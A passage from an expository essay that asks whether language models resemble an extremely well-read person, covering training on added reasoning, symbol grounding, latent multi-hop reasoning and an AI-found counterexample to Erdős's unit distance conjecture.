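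That makes the fix less impressive, because it amounts to teaching the fact twice. Ordinary models get much the same benefit when the web states a fact in both directions, so users will mostly notice the reversal curse with obscure facts. In 2026, researchers were still looking for a fix within ordinary next-token training, for instance in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

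### Training that is more like reading

If people learn more from a text because they think about it, developers could try adding that thinking to the text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) start from this idea in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treating a written text as the compressed result of a longer thought process that a good reader partly reconstructs.

Researchers split web pages about mathematics into short pieces and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, insert before each piece the background knowledge and reasoning that its author had left out. For example, one page told readers to shift their data so that its average was zero, and the inserted text explained that the results would otherwise be misleading. The researchers then continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on different versions of the material, for 8 billion tokens each time, and tested it on MATH,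 a set of competition problems.

| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Rewordings of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning steps | 19.4% |
| The 480 million tokens, with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% |

Adding the thoughts helped the model more than having 16 times as much original text. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the thoughts, is much better at mathematics than the model trained on them, so this resembles reading with a tutor's notes in the margin. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason during the test in the same format as the added thoughts. Without that, it scored 20.3%.

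To find out how much a model could do without a tutor, Ruan and colleagues had it write its own thoughts after a short start on GPT-4o-mini's. For each piece of text it wrote four candidates, and the program chose one at random, favouring those with a high weight:

weight = p(thought and text) / q(thought, given the text)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the text, and q is the probability that it would write that thought after reading the text. A thought scores well if it is simple and makes the text easier to predict, and less well if it is merely the obvious thing to write. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH improved for at least three rounds, even though the web pages stayed the same. Of these experiments, this one is most like the woman on the train, who also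 tests a guess about Florence by whether it makes sense of what she is reading.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) extended the approach to 100 billion tokens and reported gains across several model sizes. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) inserts thoughts into the text a model receives between pretraining and post-training.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from a limited amount of text if computation were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is not far from the total a child encounters. When they repeated the text too often or made the network too large, the model fit the details of that text and got worse at predicting other text. They prevented this by using weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, and by training several networks separately and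 averaging their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result their method could reach. In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

This fivefold improvement is real, but the method isn't much like reading. Several networks each train many times on the same small body of text, and their predictions are then combined, although Kim and colleagues could train a single small network to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit. The improvement is also small compared with the 116,000-fold difference between the number of words a child encounters and the number in Kimi K2's training text.

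A sequel, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), combined this approach with added text. Training on 32 rewordings of each document matched the effect of having 1.48 times as much original text. Inserting explanations between the parts of each document, an idea taken from Ruan and colleagues, matched the effect of having 1.80 times as much. A Llama model trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens wrote the added text, so the small network benefited indirectly from a much larger body of text. The researchers expect the method to work without such help but found this too expensive to test fully.

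*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that training on generated text rather than repeated text gave a lead of 4.1 percentage points, which fell only to 3.7 after later training. Artificial exercises seem less useful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested a warm-up on patterns such as correctly nested brackets. With total computation held equal, the warm-up never lowered the loss more than extra training on natural text did, even when that text was repeated. So the gains in these studies probably come from working through what a text says, as a careful reader does.

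### Fixed parameters and the context window

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when training ends. Reading a book for an evening changes a person slightly, but processing the same book for a user leaves the model's parameters exactly as they were. The model holds what it takes from the book in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Some current models have a window of a million tokens, enough for about eight books of 90,000 words.

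Many of the failures described above disappear when the relevant text is in the model's context window. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can reverse a fact if the statement is in front of it. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depends much less on how often a fact appeared in training when a search system fetches a relevant document. One mention of a fact, in one phrasing, is often enough for the model to use it. If a user pastes in two of Shakespeare's plays, the model can say which came first. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which leaves room for the thinking that Goodside found missing from training. The comparison with a reader therefore fits a model in use much better than a model in training, although B2 is about training.

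The ability to use the window this way also comes from training on a lot of text. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test the BabyLM models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that 100 million words were too few for the models to learn from a prompt reliably. They cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes through 100 million words come to only 1.3 billion tokens.

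The window doesn't give a model a lasting memory, because each new conversation starts from the same parameters. Many chatbots save notes and put them back into the window later, which works for a user's name or the state of a project but less well for a skill. After a year of studying law, a student reads a contract differently without consulting her notes, while a model with a law textbook in its window has to process the textbook again in each new conversation. The textbook also takes up room that other documents could use.

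A psychiatrist who commented on the TidBITS article compared models' false answers to confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients sincerely report things that never happened. The comparison also fits a model's fixed parameters, because these patients often keep much of what they learned before the illness but have great difficulty forming new memories. A model's limitation is easier to remedy, because its developer can train it further on new text. But training is a slow way to add a fact, and the text may need to state the fact in several phrasings and in both directions ("A is B" and "B is A") before the model can use it.

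## What words alone leave out

The woman on the train has lived in a city, so she knew what one was before she opened her book. A model trained only on text can relate the word "city" only to other words. People who compare such a model to a well-read person assume that enough reading can make up for that missing experience.

### The octopus and the Thai library

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can change what a text predictor is. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by undersea telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

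The octopus manages small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends a compliment that B often used after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, unlike Searle's Chinese room, which he assumed would give perfect answers.

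The argument behind the story has three premises:

D1. The meaning of an expression is its link to what a speaker wants to communicate, which concerns something outside language.

D2. Training on text alone gives a system the expressions without what the speakers wanted to communicate.

D3. No one can work out the link from the expressions alone.

Conclusion: no amount of text can teach a system meaning.

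In 2023, Bender proposed a thought experiment that puts the reader in the octopus's position (reprinted in part by the blog Observational Epidemiology, 2025). The reader, who knows no Thai, is in the National Library of Thailand and can use every book except those with pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. The reader has unlimited time but no one to talk to. Bender assumes that any clue to what a Thai word refers to must come from outside the text, and that a language model has nothing from outside it. She concludes that the model's only knowledge is "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form" (quoted in Bjarnason's notes, *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, 2023).

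### What the text gives away

The library contains more clues than it seems to. Thai has its own digits, and page numbers would soon show their values. Arithmetic books would then reveal the words for "plus" and "equals". A list of 118 items with weights that start at 1.008 is the periodic table, and item 79 is the word for gold.

Bender could fairly answer that this reader recognises the table only because she learned chemistry elsewhere. The reader did supply the knowledge she matched the text with, but the text still contained enough structure to single out gold.

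A common reply to D3 is that structure in text mirrors structure in the world. For example, people write about red and orange in similar ways partly because the two colours look alike. A system that predicts text well could therefore learn how things relate to one another without learning which things its words refer to, like a street map without the street names. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, suggests that some of the apparent depth of the model's answers comes from constraints in human language at scale, but it still holds that the model can't connect its words to things.

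Bender and Koller accept that networks learn which words are similar, but they call this a weak reflection of meaning. If colours formed an even circle, similarities alone could not show which word names which colour, because we could turn the circle until "red" sat where green belongs and every similarity would still hold. Real colours are less regular. A very dark blue still looks blue, while a very dark yellow looks brown or olive, so knowing which colours a few words name might be enough to place the rest.

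Jack Merullo and colleagues tested something similar in 2022. They took a language model trained only on text and a separate image-processing network, and kept the parameters of both fixed. They trained only a single layer of arithmetic to turn the image network's output into input for the language model. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. This worked best when the image network had been trained on captions, and only roughly when it hadn't. Even so, one layer is far too little to teach a model about dogs and bicycles, so the language model must already have had most of what it needed to talk about them.

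Another reply is that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that the octopus would fail. They did give GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give practical advice, though this isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, because companies have also trained them on images and human ratings. But Bender and Koller's reason for expecting failure is weak. They say the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, whereas the small networks that learned to add could solve sums they had never stored.

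Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They argued that code alone doesn't contain the information needed to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, which state what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. Language models can now predict the output of many short programs, even though no one built in a way to recognise tests. Web pages contain similar clues about the physical world, such as colour names next to the codes that make a screen show those colours.

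The story's claim that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects still holds. Experiments are needed to find out how much else the octopus would be missing.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models rate the same 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. Of the 18 scales, seven cover features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The others measure how much people experience it through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body (six scales), or by moving a particular part of the body (five scales). The researchers gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the people, four times each.

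They then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
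| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement was weakest for the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement, or that understanding it depends more on having a body.

They also think that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely tied to sight. How closely a scale was tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may differ in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't published, and Gemini didn't match people on any of the sensory scales, despite being trained on images and video.

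Two further results suggest that images were not the whole cause. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4 matched individual people on taste, which photographs can't convey. According to the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, although it was trained on text without images. More or better text may therefore have closed part of the gap.

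The test measures knowledge about experience. When the models were asked how much they experienced a word by touch or movement, they replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. A system could answer that question perfectly without ever having felt anything. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a 2026 paper, reports that another group substantially improved a model's performance on this kind of task by training it further on some of the human ratings. Those ratings are only words and numbers, so the original shortfall doesn't prove that a model needs a body to do well on the test.

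### What people blind from birth know about colour

John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. Psychologists have since found that language conveys much more than he thought.

People blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) studied whether blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that they do, since blind participants knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and could say why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they made similar inferences about objects new to them, and that this knowledge almost certainly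 comes from language.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, used a task much like the one Xu and colleagues gave the models. Seventeen Dutch speakers who had been blind since early childhood and 17 sighted people rated 100 nouns for how much people experience them through each sense. The blind participants gave sight an average of 4.09 out of 5 and the sighted ones 4.36, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of that size. The blind participants rated touch higher than the sighted ones did, at 3.35 against 2.74.

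Specific colours are harder to learn from words alone. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sort 30 animals by appearance. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture but only 0.35 for colour. Unlike the blind participants, the sighted ones put pigs with flamingos because both are pink.

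This is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to describe in words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The researchers conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is pink.

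A large language model has an advantage here, because its training text mentions pink flamingos many times. More text can supply arbitrary facts that people seldom say aloud. But blind people can touch and hear, and they live among objects, so their success doesn't show that language would teach as much to a system with no senses. Descriptions also can't give them the ability to match colours by sight. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, points out that a person blind from birth can know how colours are related and still be unable to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. Similarly, the octopus could learn how the word "coconut" is used and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

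### Ryle on knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Someone who can recite the rules of chess and every maxim about tactics may still play badly. Ryle denied that a skill consists of applying facts one already knows. People can consider a rule well or badly, so if acting skilfully always required considering the right rule first, considering that rule would require another rule, and so on without end.

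The undying reader could therefore finish every book on swimming and still be unable to swim. Philosophers still argue about Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson claimed in 2001 that knowing how to swim is a kind of knowing that, because it means knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way for you to swim. But they add that you must grasp this way of swimming practically, which a book can't do for you.

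Language models can learn skills as well as facts. When a skill consists of producing text, the training text contains examples of people performing it. A person can read a thousand proofs without attempting one, but a model in pretraining has to predict each line before it is given that line. The chess models trained on Lichess games learned to play without being given the rules.

A model can even have a skill without being able to describe accurately how it works. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the total while another computes the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

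Physical skills are different because most of the performance never gets into the text. A cycling manual may say to lean into a turn, but riders don't write down the hundreds of small corrections they make as they do it. A longer manual would contain more advice but still leave out those corrections.

### LeCun's estimate of what a child sees

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a 2024 post that text is a tiny source of data compared with sight. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

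16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun put the text used to train the biggest language models at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth of his total for the child. Kimi K2's 62 terabytes of training text would be about a nineteenth. In later talks, he assumed only one byte a second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to 115 terabytes. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is larger than that, so the comparison depends heavily on the data rate per fibre, which nobody knows well.

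Byte counts are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By the first estimate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes, more than the text of every article in the English Wikipedia. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can discover how objects behave only if the world is partly predictable. That is plausible, but a byte count doesn't measure how useful the repetition is. Children born blind receive none of this data and still learn to speak and reason, so those abilities don't require it. The estimate also leaves out what a sighted child learns by moving about and handling things.

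### Training on images, sound and action

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-authored and Meta released in June 2025, was built to learn from sight. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never trained in, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. A four-year-old can do far more with her hands. Watching video evidently helped, since 62 hours of robot data is very little, but even that much video did not replace practice.

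In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence combined reading, seeing and doing in a system called π0.5. The company trained it on robot recordings and on captioned pictures and questions from the web, and robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Without the web material, the robots were worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. So knowledge that people had put into words and pictures helped a machine act, once it had some practice at acting.

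Results for sound suggest that text holds some of the structure of sound. Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung reported in 2025 that telling a text-only model to imagine hearing a scene made its internal activity more like that of a network trained on audio. The similarity is in how the two systems arrange information, and doesn't mean the text model could recognise a voice.

Many leading models are now trained on images as well as text, but they still don't describe concepts as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models, asking them to list the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to mention sensations, feelings and social situations. No model's answers had a correlation with people's above 0.37. The models came closer when they only had to give ratings, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. The study also found internal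 features for such properties in Google's Gemma models. Models therefore seem to hold more of this knowledge than their unprompted answers show.

### What this means for the well-read comparison

A person who has read everything about wine can explain why a Barolo tastes of tar and roses, but she has to drink some before she can recognise one in a blind tasting. The objection from missing senses applies to abilities like this, which depend on perceiving something directly or controlling a body. It also applies to details that people rarely write down, such as how bread dough feels when it is ready. More text helps with these only to the extent that someone has described them. Training on images, sound and action can supply some of the rest, but the model does not gain those abilities by reading.

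The objection applies only weakly to most of what people admire in a well-read person, such as knowing history and law, comparing arguments, writing well or following a proof. A historian knows Julius Caesar almost entirely through texts. But she knows from her own life what it is like to be cold or to cross a river, which may help her notice when a source is implausible. It is still unclear how much a model loses by lacking that experience, because the rating studies test single words, not historical judgment.

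## Whether a reader of everything makes discoveries

Mathematics and much of science depend on things people can write down, so a reader of everything ought to be good at them. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had discovered nothing. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reprints Patel's argument. He said that models had memorised nearly all human knowledge, yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure.

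This works as an argument against the well-read comparison:

E1. A moderately intelligent person who had memorised most of what people have written would make discoveries by connecting facts.

E2. Language models have memorised that much and have discovered nothing.

Conclusion: a language model is not like an extremely well-read person.

E1 is a guess about someone who has never existed, but there is some evidence for it, because published papers do contain undiscovered connections that a reader can find. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found that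 it helped some patients.

E2 overstates how much models have memorised. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K2 could store at most about an eighth of its training text. But even an eighth is far more than any person remembers, so the models' lack of discoveries still needed explaining.

### Answers offered by 2025

The economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023 about whether language models had made discoveries, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By 2025 he found this "less clear". Tens of millions of people had used chatbots by then, and some had surely asked them for discoveries.

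*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points to two things that models lack. They don't keep learning while people use them, and Gwern knows of no one who has produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. Models also don't think between tasks. People's minds wander when idle, and they sometimes have an idea about something they stopped thinking about years ago.

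Gwern proposes giving models something similar. A program would pick two stored facts at random and have a model look for a connection between them. A second prompt would score each connection for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program would save the good ones to use in further combinations. Nearly all the pairs would be worthless, and he guesses that this "daydreaming" could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

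The number of pairs shows why knowing a lot doesn't automatically lead to discoveries. With n facts there are

n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs

A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. A person who spent one second on each pair would need 16,000 years, and a model that wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair would produce 32 times as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on. Anyone who makes discoveries by connecting facts therefore needs a way to choose which pairs to consider, and this ability is taken for granted in E1.

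Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested another reason to Patel in 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*). A model continues a text with probable tokens, and a surprising link to a distant field is improbable almost by definition. Patel replied that the training data matters more than the way a model produces text. If developers train a model on problems that can be solved only by connecting two fields, turning to another field becomes the probable next step.

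### Can a model join two facts it learned separately?

Researchers have tested a small version of Patel's question by training models on facts in separate documents and checking whether the models could combine them.

The most encouraging result is in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337", and real, named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement said that City 50337 was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No single statement identified the city, but someone with a globe and enough of these distances could work out that it was Paris. After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was in France and name a food people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

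In other tasks, models trained only on single coin flips could describe the coin's bias, and models trained on inputs and outputs of a function could sometimes define it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. But the ability was unreliable, and the models failed completely on some functions.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested four models on what looks like an easier task, combining two facts. They taught the models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models learned both facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 examples of facts joined in this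 way.

One possible reason is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. To answer in one pass, the model has to find Russ's wife in an earlier layer than the one that holds her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried to arrange this by training facts about marriages into the lower layers and facts about birthplaces into the higher ones, but the model still failed. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, offers evidence that a network must learn each fact twice to combine facts in one pass, but only once if it can write out the steps.

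Models could combine the invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite language.

More recent models do better, but only over short chains. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of questions that join two real facts without writing anything down, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, and 34% of those that join three. Every model was at or near chance with four. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open models on questions like "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", after checking that the models knew each fact:

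| Facts to join | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not stated | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | at most 12% | falls steeply with each added fact |

In a related test, Detkov and colleagues gave 15 models a list of connections between points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. Models ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters showed the same sharp drop in accuracy between one step and two, so a larger network doesn't remove the problem.

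Training on text may not reward this kind of joining much either. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a network that passes the linking name from one stage of its calculation to the next. Two of its three versions joined facts almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers, but when they were trained to predict every token, as in pretraining, their accuracy rose and then declined. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models that could name a person's friend and the friend's birthday rarely gave the birthday of "X's friend" in most of the settings tested.

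These results give Cowen's quip some support. A model trained on both of Swanson's sets of papers would not necessarily connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, just as the reversal curse can keep it from recalling a fact in reverse. But if something leads it to write both facts down, it can usually connect them. On this evidence, discoveries should come from models that write at length about a specific question, as the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024 do.

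### Ten solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists about 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them that had been open for decades. Bloom replied that he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post.

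Finding a forgotten paper is the sort of useful help one would want from a well-read colleague, but it isn't a discovery. The episode also showed how hard it is to tell whether E2 is true, because an answer that looks new to an expert may be in a paper the expert has never seen.

Real solutions followed within months. In January 2026 a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, and a friend used GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle to get what Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes as the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. People and AI, separately or together, solved about 50 of the problems in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Several were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. Bloom was annoyed that people had begun to call all of Erdős's problems trivial, so that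 April he published a list of ten important ones. An OpenAI model solved one of them a month later.

### Dots one unit apart

Mathematicians study how many pairs among n dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. With five dots, the most is seven pairs. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large n, so they try to work out how fast it grows as n increases.

In a square grid with dots one unit apart, each dot far enough from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Shrinking the spacing to 1/5 gives it 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a dot three steps across and four steps up is also one unit away. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The finer spacing helps only if the grid is large enough. In a 16 × 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs of dots one unit apart and 1/√65 gives only 912, because more of the neighbours fall beyond the edge.

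By choosing the spacing well, Erdős showed in 1946 that the number of pairs can grow at least as fast as

n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs could not keep up with n^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε above zero. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

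In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the new construction gives about n^1.014 pairs at unit distance for n dots. Each time the number of dots doubles, the number of pairs per dot rises by about 1%, however many dots there already are. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹, so the advantage wouldn't show in any pattern a person could draw. Understanding AI shows a similar arrangement with 1,345 dots and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 dots has 7,632.

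### How the counterexample works

The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Mathematicians write the grid point that is a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives 3/5 + (4/5)i, which is exactly one unit from zero. This is the diagonal step in the grid with spacing 1/5. Numbers with more factors give more such steps.

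The model replaced this system with much richer ones, called number fields. In outline, the construction has four steps:

1. Take a number field whose members each have f different positions in the plane. Treating all f positions together as coordinates turns the members into a regular grid in a space of many dimensions.
2. Find many members that are exactly one unit from zero in every position. As with 2 + i and 2 − i, these come from the ways in which ordinary primes split into factors.
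3. Keep the grid points inside a region of fixed size, then use only one of their f positions to put them back on the page. Any two that differ by a member from step 2 are one unit apart.
4. Repeat with fields that have larger and larger f.

Suppose the fields give at most A^f dots and at least B^f/2 pairs, for fixed numbers A and B. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n to the power

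log B / log A

which is above 1 and doesn't depend on f. With the invented values A = 100 and B = 107, the exponent would be about 1.015. The difficulty is to keep A and B fixed as f grows. The model used sequences of fields that Golod and Shafarevich had shown to exist in the 1960s.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Sawin explains why people had missed this. The natural generalisation is to choose one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's old result whichever field is chosen, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model kept the region fixed and changed the field.

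### What the model did and what people added

According to Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians who checked the proof, the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the wording with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that nobody intervened between giving the model the problem and getting the solution.

The success was repeatable. A chart from OpenAI shows that the model solved the problem in about half of its runs when it was allowed to write the most, so ten such runs would produce at least one solution 99.9% of the time. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, also solved it after a small hint.

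The original proof was correct, but the mathematicians made it simpler and more general. The model had used several primes and a delicate argument to control how all of them split. Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The group also pointed out that stronger results about such fields had already been published, making part of the model's argument unnecessary. Their simplified proof fits on a few pages. Its exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still disproves the conjecture. Sawin's exponent of 1.014 took further work.

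Their published remarks range from praise to criticism. Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have original ideas and carry them out. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about the problem and answered with a "moderated yes", because it showed how much number theory can contribute but supplied no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. Mathematicians would assume that a person who left out those citations had found the ideas independently, but the model had probably been trained on that work.

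### Reading, persistence and doubt

The remarks suggest three reasons why a model found the counterexample when people hadn't: it had read more widely, it could keep working for longer, and it pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong.

Breadth clearly helped. Most people who worked on the problem specialized in combinatorics or geometry, and few knew the number theory. Wood believes the group who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and told them to look for one, but no one had a reason to do that. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because number theorists had heard of the problem too.

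Jacob Tsimerman's case is the most informative. He knew the number theory and had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He even thought of letting the degree increase, which was the crucial step, but didn't pursue it because such constructions are hard to keep track of, take a long time and often fail. He already had the knowledge and doubted the claim, so the difference in his case was persistence.

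Gowers had the opposite problem. He had thought about the conjecture a little but never considered trying to disprove it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". That hint is worth one bit to someone who thinks a proof and a disproof are equally likely, and −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, to someone who gives a disproof a 5% chance. Shankar reports that the model, by contrast, spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample.

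The model's persistence and its doubt may both come from having little to lose. A mathematician who spends months on an unlikely disproof loses that time for other work. A model's run costs its owner money, but the model has no career to harm by pursuing a long shot. If so, its willingness to doubt Erdős needn't reflect good judgment about the conjecture.

The undying reader would have both the breadth and the time. In this respect the model resembles her more than it resembles an ordinary well-read person, who has to choose what to work on. The result also weakens the case for idle thinking and continual learning, because the model had a specific problem to solve and no one has reported that its parameters changed while it worked.

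### Grinding, connecting and constructing

The counterexample makes E2 false, at least in mathematics. Patel accepts this in his conversation with Sanderson. He says that the unit distance result was the kind of connection he had asked for and that he was now moving the goalposts. But his original example was a medical cure, which no one can confirm just by checking an argument.

Sanderson distinguishes three ways to solve a famous problem. The first is "raw hustle", a very long chain of reasoning without new ideas. The second is a "lightning bolt", a connection between two fields that experts had kept apart. His example is a conversation in which the number theorist Hugh Montgomery mentioned a formula he had found while studying prime numbers, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from the physics of atomic nuclei. The third is "mountain building", the creation of a new theory. Generations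 of mathematicians had to develop two large theories before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting them.

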